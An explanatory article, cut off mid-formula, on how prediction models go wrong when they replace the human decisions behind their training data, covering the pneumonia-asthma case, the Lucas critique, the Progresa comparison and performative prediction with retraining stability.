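# When AI systems replace the human oversight policies that produced their training data

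## How a model learns from decisions it will later replace

Many machine-learning models use records of what happened to earlier people to predict what will happen to a person, such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will repay a loan. Those earlier outcomes depended partly on human decisions, such as which patients doctors treated and which applicants lenders accepted. If an organisation then hands these decisions to the model, the human practice behind the records stops, and the patterns the model learned may no longer hold. Economists, medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers have written about this problem, usually under different names. It now also arises in AI development, where models trained on people's ratings of AI output take over the rating.

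### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a research group in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight statistical and machine-learning methods. The models used findings such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma to estimate the chance of dying in hospital. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. The researchers built each model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

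The models performed well by the usual measures. About 11% of the patients died, but among the 30% whom each model rated at lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

The problem came to light through one of the less accurate methods, a program that produced readable if-then rules, which *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the rule looked absurd. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts that when the team asked the project's doctors about it, they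 thought it over and said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment was good enough to push their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients. The rule program had found the asthma pattern, so the network had surely found it too, and nobody could look inside the network to see what similar patterns it had learned. Logistic regression, a simpler formula that adds up a weight for each finding, had also given asthma a protective weight, but a person could see that weight and change its sign. The team went ahead only with models that people could read this way. No asthmatic patient went home because of the rule, so the case is a near miss.

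The worry about hidden patterns was justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

The intensive-care explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. Caruana and colleagues do not compare asthmatic patients inside and outside intensive care, and there is some reason to think that admission is only part of the explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is a cohort study of people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care. Of the 125 with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, against 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. These are raw rates for a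 different illness, so they are weak evidence about pneumonia, but they are consistent with other causes contributing alongside the treatment.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how a true pattern can produce a bad decision. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. Of the asthmatic patients, 5% die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they don't. Of the other 900, 10% die wherever doctors treat them. The doctors send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, so 5 asthmatic patients and 90 others die, 95 in all.

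A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest. Both figures are correct. The hospital then starts sending home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. All 100 asthmatic patients go home, and 20 of them die instead of 5, which raises total deaths to 110. The hospital keeps the other 900 patients, who would have done equally well at home.

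In this example, the doctors' practice is the historical policy, π0, the human rule or practice in force when the hospital recorded its data. "Send home below 8%" is the replacement policy, πf, the decision rule that follows from the deployed model. The notation comes from *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), which applies it to outcome prediction models. These models estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death or default, from a person's recorded features.

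### What the model actually estimates

Each patient gets one decision, and the record shows what followed from it. What would have happened to the same patient under the other decision is the counterfactual outcome, and nobody observes it. Write Y¹ for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y⁰ for the outcome without it, with 1 standing for death, and let π0(x) be the share of patients with recorded features x whom the doctors treated. The risk that a model learns from the records is then

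P(Y = 1 | X = x) = π0(x) · P(Y¹ = 1 | X = x) + (1 − π0(x)) · P(Y⁰ = 1 | X = x)

The risk the model learns is an average of the treated and untreated risks, weighted by how often the doctors treated patients like this one. Because they sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the average is 5%. If they had sent only two thirds, it would have been 10%, and asthma would have seemed to make no difference. If they had sent none, it would have been 20%. Asthma appears protective in the first case and dangerous in the last, although the disease and the treatment are the same and only the doctors' policy, π0, changes.

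The formula in this simple form assumes that the doctors based their decisions only on the recorded features. In practice, doctors also use soft information, which they know but do not record, such as how frail a patient looks. The treated and untreated patients then differ in ways that are not recorded in the data, so comparing the two groups gives a biased estimate of the treatment's effect.

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. It estimates that a 50-year-old starting on haemodialysis has a 43% chance of dying within ten years if transplants continue at the rate of recent years, and a 59 to 62% chance, depending on the method, if nobody receives a transplant. Either figure could be described as the patient's risk, and a model trained without accounting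 for transplants gives the lower one.

Confusing the risk without treatment with the risk under existing treatment practice matters most when a prediction is used to decide who gets treated. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Treatment Drop-in* that offering treatment to people at high predicted risk implicitly assumes that the prediction is their risk without treatment, which it often isn't. QRISK3, a British tool that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, was built from data on people who were not taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at the start, and its developers disregarded whether those people began taking them later. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that a doctor who reads the score as an untreated risk will therefore underestimate that risk and may prescribe too little.

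### When the records cannot supply the answer

Better statistics can recover the untreated risk from the same data only if there is overlap, meaning that the historical policy sometimes took each possible decision for every kind of case. The invented hospital has no overlap for asthma. Its doctors treated every asthmatic patient, so π0 is 1, the second term of the formula vanishes, and the records contain no evidence of the 20% risk. Adding a million more patients from the same hospital would not help. Deleting the asthma column would not help either, because the model would then give everyone the average risk of 9.5%, which is less than half of what an asthmatic patient faces at home.

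The actual pneumonia data lacked overlap in a more basic way, because every patient in them was in hospital and the decision at issue was whether to send people home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for the asthmatic patients if the doctors' explanation is right. They also explained that the ideal data would never exist, because a trial that randomly sent severely ill people home would be unethical.

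Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) partly addressed this problem in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, using a later dataset of 2,287 patients at five institutions that included people treated outside hospital. Having both kinds of patient was an improvement, though doctors had still chosen who went where. Human decisions also helped determine the outcome being predicted, because the study defined a "dire outcome" as death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies.

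An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal any of this. Researchers usually report discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, measured as AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it (ties count as half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On the invented hospital's old records, the model is perfectly calibrated and its AUC is 0.53, which is low only because the model sorts people into two groups with similar risks. Once the rule is running, patients with a predicted risk of 5% die at a rate of 20%, and the AUC falls to 0.45, worse than chance. Even a careful test on more patients under the old practice would have found nothing wrong.

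*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fault lies in estimating the chance of an outcome on the assumption that clinicians will keep deciding as they always have. Larger datasets and more flexible algorithms improve the estimate but don't remove the assumption.

### Five routes to failure

The asthma case shows one way that replacing people can make a model fail. There are at least four others, and several can affect the same system at once.

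1. Treatment effects absorbed into outcomes. Intensive care kept asthmatic patients alive, and the model credited their survival to the asthma.
2. Outcomes missing for refused cases. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a gap that credit analysts try to fill with guesses called reject inference. Outcomes that exist only for the cases that the historical policy let through go by the name of selective labels.
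3. Human actions used as model inputs. In the pneumonia data, patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look well. If a protocol starts ordering the test for everyone, or for no one, the blank loses its meaning; some hospital sepsis scores have the same weakness, since they take clinicians' orders as inputs.
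4. People changing their behaviour in response. News of a forecast that oil will rise by $20 sends buyers into the market at once, and the price overshoots the forecast, an example that Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.
5. Retraining on data that the model has shaped. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, a hospital refuses them a life-support machine because the cut-off is 10%, they die, and the retrained model puts the next such patients at 0%.

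The routes can be noticed at different times. Absorbed treatment effects and missing outcomes are in the records before deployment, and a person who knows how the decisions were made can look for them, as the pneumonia team did. A human action among the inputs is also visible early, although it does no damage until the humans change what they do. Behavioural responses and contaminated retraining data arise only once the model is in use, so inspecting the original dataset cannot reveal them.

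Whether the model fails depends on how it is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that predicts pneumonia deaths to set its prices. For the insurer, the low risk predicted for asthmatic patients is correct, because doctors will keep treating them as before. The same model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that treatment.

### Advice and replacement

The pneumonia researchers intended their models to advise doctors, not to take over the decision. Ambrosino and colleagues envisioned a physician consulting the model when unsure about a patient, ideally a model simple enough to work through on paper. In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues suggested testing such an aid by giving it to a random subset of clinicians and comparing patient outcomes. They called predictive accuracy necessary but probably insufficient.

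Doctors can ignore a model's advice, which limits the damage. If the doctors in the invented hospital followed the rule for 30 of the 100 asthmatic patients and sent the other 70 to intensive care, an average of 9.5 would die, compared with 5 under the old practice and 20 under the rule alone. Even 9.5 is probably too high, because a doctor who knows about asthma would overrule the model in just these cases. Doctors also see the patient in person, which brings soft information back into the decision.

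Using a model to advise doctors rather than replace them also helps whoever builds the next model. Doctors who follow only some of the recommendations will produce records of both decisions for similar patients, so some overlap remains. A threshold rule acting alone treats everyone with the same features identically, so πf(x) is 0 or 1 for every x, and new records contain only one decision for each kind of case.

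A prediction model can replace a doctor's judgment even when the doctor formally makes the decision. Many such models enter medicine through care protocols that attach a particular action to a particular score, as van Amsterdam and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. A doctor who always follows the protocol is in effect leaving the decision to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often clinicians do what the model recommends. Without that figure, a change in outcomes after deployment is hard to interpret.

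### Ordinary drift

Models also become outdated for reasons unrelated to their use, such as when patients get older, a new antibiotic arrives, or a different strain of pneumonia spreads. Engineers generally call all such changes drift. Balcarcel and colleagues use "model drift" more narrowly, for the change clinicians cause when they act on a model's predictions.

In the formula above, a new antibiotic changes the treated risk and an ageing population changes the mix of patients. Both are ordinary drift, which would worsen a model's predictions even if no hospital used it. Deployment replaces π0 with πf, and that change alone can worsen the predictions. One way to distinguish drift from the effect of deployment is therefore to compare hospitals that use the model with similar hospitals that do not.

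Fresh data will usually fix a model that a new antibiotic has made outdated, but it would not fix the model in the invented hospital. A model refitted on the first year's results would estimate asthmatic patients' risk at 20%, and they would go back to intensive care. The next refit, on the second year's records, would estimate their risk at 5%, and they would be sent home again.

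## The Lucas critique and its empirical tests

In the 1970s, economists who used large statistical models to compare government policies had a problem like the invented hospital's. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons gave no useful information about the policies' effects, even if the models forecast well.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas wrote the standard model of the time as

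y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, x is what the government sets, such as tax rates, and ε is random shocks. θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist puts each policy's path for x into the fitted equation and compares the results. This works only if θ is the same under both policies.

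Lucas saw no reason to expect the equations' parameters, θ, to stay fixed when policy changes. The equations summarise decisions by households and firms, which depend on what people expect. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend more of it than one that expects the government to reverse it next year. When the government adopts a new policy and people understand it, they decide differently, and θ changes.

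He therefore proposed treating a policy as a rule, x = G(y, λ, η), where λ describes the rule and η is random variation in how the government applies it. The rest of the economy follows F(y, x, θ(λ), ε). A change in λ affects the economy directly through x and indirectly through θ. Economists can hope to predict the indirect effect if the government announces a clear rule, but not if it makes a series of unexplained decisions, because then nobody knows what people expect.

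Good short-term forecasts could hide the problem. Lucas noted that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947 and often refitted their equations. When a model's errors ran in one direction for several periods, forecasters shifted its intercept to cancel the errors. These habits kept the forecasts accurate while θ drifted, and Lucas thought that part of the drift came from people adapting to new conditions. Such a model can track the economy well and still be useless for judging an untried policy. The pneumonia models had a similar flaw even though they passed their accuracy tests.

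### A temporary tax credit

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which gives firms a discount on new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how American tax changes affected investment, using a method that treats every change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they hurry to buy before it ends.

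Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas assumed that machinery wears out at 15% a year and that a firm's cost of capital is 14%. The cost of using the machine for a year is the purchase price plus 14%, minus the value of the 85% that remains. If there is never a credit, that is $114 − $85 = $29. This leaves out the tax on profits, which does not affect the comparison.

If firms believe the credit is permanent, they pay $90 for a machine, or $102.60 with the cost of capital. New machines will also be 10% cheaper next year, so the remaining 85% of the old one will be worth only $76.50. The cost for the year is $26.10, a fall of $2.90.

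Suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, with an average gap of five years, and firms know this. When the credit is on, they again pay $102.60 in all, but machines return to full price next year, so the remainder is worth $85 and the year costs $17.60. When the credit is off, the one-in-five chance that it will return next year and reduce the value of used machinery lowers the remainder's expected value to $83.30, so the year costs $30.70. Turning the credit on therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit.

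In Lucas's model, the amount of machinery that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost, so the effect on investment is also 4.5 times as large. If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about 7. Economists who assumed that firms saw the credit as permanent would badly underestimate its effect, even though the machines and the size of the discount are the same. Lucas offered these figures only as rough magnitudes. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought more realistic delays would probably reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

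Lucas made the same argument about inflation. Many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation, because past data showed the two moving in opposite directions (the Phillips curve). In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for higher demand for their own product. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5% and people expect 2% inflation. The records will show output 1% above trend in years when inflation is 4%. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect it and output returns to trend.

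### Structural relationships

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics, Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen in particular, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Ragnar Frisch had set out the logic in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it with a car in 1944. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure exactly how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator, but that relationship may no longer hold once some part of the engine changes, even though the physical laws behind the engine still do.

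Economists call a relationship structural if it still holds after a given policy change. The same relationship can be structural for one change and not for another. For example, the driver's measurements are good enough for choosing a speed on the same road, but may not be enough on a different one. Marschak made this point in 1953, arguing that the changes a decision-maker is considering determine how much an adviser needs to know about the underlying mechanism.

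### What changes when a model takes over decisions

The risk that a model learns from medical records depends on the historical policy, just as Lucas's θ depends on λ. If the risks with and without treatment stay the same when the replacement policy πf takes over, the change in a patient group's overall risk is

[πf(x) − π0(x)] × [risk with treatment − risk without treatment]

For the invented hospital's asthmatic patients, the change is (0 − 1) × (5% − 20%), a rise of 15 percentage points. The change is zero if the new rule treats the same share of these patients as the doctors did, or if the treatment has no effect. The two treatment-specific risks are structural for this policy change, but the learned risk is not.

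A model builder might try to solve the problem by adding the treatment to the model's inputs. That can fail if doctors used information missing from the records, such as frailty. Suppose half the patients with the same recorded features are frail. Without treatment, 30% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die, and treatment halves both rates. Doctors treat only the frail patients. The records show that 15% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients died, so the treatment looks harmful. If the hospital starts treating everyone with these features, 10% will die, but the model will predict 15%.

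The real effect of a treatment can change too. If a rule sends twice as many people to the same intensive-care unit, each of them may get less attention. Staff may also watch patients less closely after seeing a low risk score, so untreated patients would get worse care than untreated patients in the records did.

### When people adapt

In the original hospital example, the new decision rule raised deaths even though no patient behaved differently. Lucas was concerned with a different mechanism, in which people learn about a new policy and respond to it.

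Suppose asthmatic patients hear that the hospital sends people like them home, and half of them, 50 people, stop mentioning their asthma. They join the 900 patients with no recorded asthma. The hospital keeps them on an ordinary ward, where 20% of them die, and that group's death rate rises from 10% to about 10.5%. The treatment-specific risk for a recorded type of patient has itself changed, because different people now have that record.

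The two mechanisms need different remedies. If it were ethical, a randomised trial before deployment could have measured the 5% and 20% risks, which are all the hospital needs to know if everyone behaves as before. It would not have measured how many patients would hide their asthma once they knew the rule. To learn that, the hospital would need a trial of the rule itself among people who know about it.

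People can adapt to a policy for several reasons. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) gives the example of a fuel tax. People buy less fuel because it costs more, which is an ordinary response to price. The tax may also lead them to expect hard times and save more, care more about the environment, or join a protest that spreads as others join. These other responses change how people make decisions, so past data on fuel prices and purchases would give a misleading prediction. Only the change in expectations is Lucas's own mechanism. People also respond to scoring rules. Participants in a field experiment changed their behaviour to raise their scores, and subprime lenders that could sell their loans gathered less soft information about borrowers.

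The formula gives the size of the change when nobody adapts. How much people adapt is harder to predict, because it depends on whether they notice the new policy, care about it and can respond. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly with data on central banks.

### Econometric tests

*The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. It found almost no empirical support for the critique and many studies that contradicted it.

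Many of these studies tested for super exogeneity. A researcher first shows that the behaviour of a policy variable, such as an interest rate, changed at some point, then checks whether an equation for people's behaviour kept the same coefficients through the change. If it did, the equation appears to be structural for that change. Ericsson and Irons gave an equation for British money demand as an example that passed.

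An equation can pass the super exogeneity test because people did not adapt or because the test missed their adaptation. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined the second possibility by simulating an economy in which people look ahead. Policy changes substantially affected behaviour in this economy, but the test could not detect the effect in small samples. If Lindé is right, much of the evidence that Ericsson and Irons gathered is weak.

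Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, also used simulations but reached a different conclusion. He started from published estimates of how the US Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour. One estimate was that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points from 1987. Rudebusch built model economies in which people looked ahead to varying degrees, so Lucas's critique was true by construction. For each combination of economy and policy change, he generated 5,000 samples, each with 120 quarters under the old rule and 120 under the new one. He then fitted a simple model that ignored expectations and tested whether its coefficients had changed.

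The test would give a positive result in about 5% of samples even if nothing had changed. In the median case with forward-looking people, it gave a positive result in 6% of samples, and in the most favourable case, in 15.8%. The test had several advantages that real researchers lack, including the exact date of the change and simulated people who recognised the new rule at once.

Rudebusch argued that the test found little because the fitted coefficients differed only modestly from one policy rule to another. He also criticised Lindé for using a type of model that fits real economic fluctuations poorly, and for using policy rules based on the money supply, which are hard to interpret for much of the period.

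His result depends on his assumptions. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, to a value he considered fairly extreme, the highest detection rate rose to 45%. He also had to strengthen some of the Fed's estimated pre-1980 responses to inflation, because the simulated economy was otherwise unstable. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, kept a weak early response in their simulations and found that the policy change altered both the coefficients of the fitted model and the size of its random errors. A standard stability test assumes that the errors are equally variable before and after the change, so it can miss the change in the coefficients.

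Building expectations into a model does not necessarily make it more stable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models with forward-looking people may be less stable than simpler models that fit the data better. If a model misdescribes how people form expectations, its supposedly structural parameters will change with policy too.

The central-bank studies suggest that people's adaptation to a moderate policy change can be small, or at least hard to detect. These studies are weak evidence about replacing human decision-makers. A hospital that stops treating a group it always treated makes a much larger change than a central bank that responds more strongly to inflation, and outcomes can change even if patients do not adapt. Rudebusch himself warned that a model that is stable under past policy changes may be unsuitable for judging policies outside historical experience.

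### The Progresa comparison

The Mexican anti-poverty programme Progresa allowed a more direct test, because it introduced a policy that was absent from the earlier data. It paid poor families, on average, about a quarter of household income if their children attended school at least 85% of the time. Between 1997 and 1999 the programme ran a randomised experiment in 506 villages, with 320 assigned to treatment and 186 to control.

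In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used these data to test a structural model that explicitly represented parents' choices about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without data from families receiving payments, then used it to predict attendance once the payments began. *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) tested five machine-learning methods on the same task. The training data were 12,595 entries from both groups of villages in 1997, before payments began, and from the control villages in 1998. The test data were 4,626 entries from the treatment villages in 1998.

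The table gives errors in predicted attendance rates, in percentage points, across eight groups of children defined by age, sex and school progress. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Average error, training data | Average error, families offered payments | Root-mean-square error, families offered payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 2.03 | 2.76 | 4.04 |
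| CART (a decision tree) | 4.58 | 2.53 | 3.09 |
| C4.5 (a decision tree) | 0.86 | 2.54 | 3.32 |
| LASSO (a penalised regression) | 3.90 | 2.31 | 2.66 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 1.06 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Adaboost (many trees built in sequence) | 3.72 | 2.15 | 2.65 |

All five machine-learning methods had smaller errors than the structural model on the families offered payments. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice, at least for this kind of programme.

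The details make that conclusion less secure. Chen reports that neither single decision tree captured any effect of the payments, yet both predicted more accurately than the structural model. They can hardly have done so by predicting how families would respond to the payments. CART also had a larger average error on its training data than on the new data, which is unusual. It had predicted too much attendance in 22 of the 24 training comparisons. The payments then raised attendance, so its overprediction probably offset part of the effect it had missed.

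The structural model did worse than the machine-learning models mainly because of its errors on two small groups, teenage girls and boys who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 and 8.4 points. For the four other groups of older children, its errors were between 0.5 and 1.3 points, smaller than those of most of the machine-learning predictions. Chen's sample of children also differed somewhat from Todd and Wolpin's, so the comparison is slightly uneven.

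In a second comparison, Chen had each model simulate a family's history from the parents' marriage onwards. The structural model's errors stayed below 10 points, while the largest machine-learning error was 38.7. In this comparison the machine-learning methods also had to predict income, pregnancies and failed school years, and mistakes in one year carried over into the next. The families had received no payments, so the result shows how errors build up over time, not how well the models predict responses to a new policy.

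## Performative stability and what retraining converges to

Chen's comparison tested each model on a single change of policy. An organisation that hands decisions to a model usually keeps collecting new data, refitting the model and deploying the new version. In the invented hospital, this routine never settled on one model, because each refit reversed the previous one's decision. In other settings it does settle, and computer scientists have worked out when that happens and whether the resulting model is good.

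Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data it is later judged on, because people act on it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for this effect. Suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote if the published forecast were zero, and gains 0.3 points for each percentage point forecast. A forecast of 50% would produce a vote of 55%, but a forecast of about 57.1% would come true. Such a forecast always exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

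### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the original *Performative Prediction*, extended this reasoning to machine-learning models, which make a separate prediction for each person. They describe the population's reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z, for instance by squaring the gap between the predicted and actual outcome. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

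PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data that test them. This leads to two different ideas of a best model:

- θ is performatively stable if no other θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ).
- θ is performatively optimal if no other θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ′).

Retraining a stable model on the data from its own deployment returns the same model, so a bank can check for stability with data it already has. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains why the bank cannot check for optimality with that data. It would need to know how borrowers would have behaved under models it never deployed, which is the same difficulty that Lucas's policy advisers had.

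### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics is easier to follow with loans. If a bank's predictions had no influence, 70% of applicants who have missed a payment before and 30% of the others would default, which is 20 points either side of 50%. The model predicts 50% plus θ for the first group and 50% minus θ for the second, so θ is the only number it has to learn.

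The bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default, and lower interest to the rest, which makes them less likely to default. Suppose the actual default rates become 50% ± (μ + εθ), where μ = 0.2 is the difference that exists without the model and ε = 0.2 is the strength of the model's influence.

Ordinary learning on data collected before the model was deployed gives θ = 0.20. Once the bank deploys that model, the first group defaults at 74% instead of the predicted 70%, so the bank retrains. Each retraining sets θ to 0.2 plus 0.2 times its previous value.

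| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, missed-payment group | Actual rate after deployment | Mean squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| First refit | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
| Second refit | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 |
| Stable model | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable value is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model overstates the first group's risk by almost seven points but has lower error, because the overstatement pushes the two groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

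Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have an error of 0.1944, compared with the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, which lowers its error to 0.1833. The improvement comes entirely from steering, which causes some borrowers to default.

### When retraining settles

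Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit. The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature for the loss. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best fit, so a small disturbance in the data cannot move the best fit far.

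The proof compares two models, θ and φ, and their refits, G(θ) and G(φ). The data that the two models produce differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ. At G(φ), the slope of the average loss on φ's data is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there. Moving to θ's data can change that slope by at most β times the difference in the data. But strong convexity requires the slope to be at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to the best fit on θ's data, which is G(θ). Putting these together gives

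‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. In the loan example, the distance to the stable model shrinks by a factor of five each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

The theorem covers only replacing one model with another, and its ε limits how much the data can differ between the two. The data under the historical policy, π0, may be very different from the data under any model. Handing the decisions to a model can therefore do a great deal of damage on the first day even if ε is tiny, and the theorem guarantees only that later rounds of retraining will settle.

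### When retraining does not settle

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never converge if any one of the conditions fails. Without strong convexity, this can happen however weak the model's influence is. Suppose the loss is the outcome times θ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is one thousandth of θ. If θ starts at 1, the outcome is slightly positive, so retraining moves θ to −1 to minimize the loss. The outcome then becomes slightly negative, so the next retraining moves θ back to 1, and the cycle repeats. Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss is not smooth, or when it is smooth and strongly convex but ε reaches γ/β.

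A sudden jump in people's response can leave no stable model. In another of their examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no prediction comes true. The optimal prediction is one half, which is always off by one half.

The invented hospital has the same structure. If the model predicts a death rate below 8% for asthmatic patients, 20% of them die. If it predicts 8% or higher, 5% die, so no prediction matches the death rate that results from it.

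Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, say that such jumps are common whenever decision-makers act on a cut-off, as doctors and schools often do. A replacement policy such as "treat if predicted risk exceeds 10%" uses such a cut-off. The jump is more abrupt when more people are near the cut-off. If patients' predicted risks are spread evenly, a slight change in the model moves only a few of them across it, and the data as a whole may change gradually. The hospital's jump is so abrupt because all 100 asthmatic patients have the same score.

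A cleverer search than retraining will not generally help when the model's influence is strong. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a single stable model becomes PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method. This holds even for squared error and a population that responds linearly. The result concerns the hardest cases with many parameters, so a bank whose model has two or three parameters could still search for a stable model directly.

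### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining with a simulated bank. They took 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression to ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they had. After each deployment, every applicant shifted each of these three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk, but their actual chance of default stayed the same.

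The conference version of *Performative Prediction* plots results for ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds at the low end and never settled at the high end. Only 0.01 met the theorem's condition for guaranteed convergence, because the experiment's settings put γ at about 0.054 and β at 2 or more, which limits ε to about 0.027 or lower.

The condition seems stricter than necessary. A slower form of retraining takes one small step towards the best fit each round. None of the four values met the condition for that method, but it still settled at the low ones.

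The simulation is weak evidence about real lending. The default data are real, but the researchers chose the formula for how applicants respond. At ε = 1,000, applicants would shift a feature with a weight of only 0.01 by ten standard deviations, which is hard to picture as human behaviour. The simulated bank also learns whether every applicant defaults, including those it would have refused.

### Stable models can be bad models

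Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model cannot be very far from an optimal one if the model's influence is weak. The distance between their parameters is at most

2Lε/γ

where L limits how much the loss on a case can change when the case itself moves by one unit. With a small ε this is reassuring. In the loan example the two models differ by only 0.083, and their errors by about 2%.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the bound can also be useless. Their example has one stable model, and it is the worst model available. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and the outcome z is always εθ. Substituting the outcome into the loss gives a performative risk of

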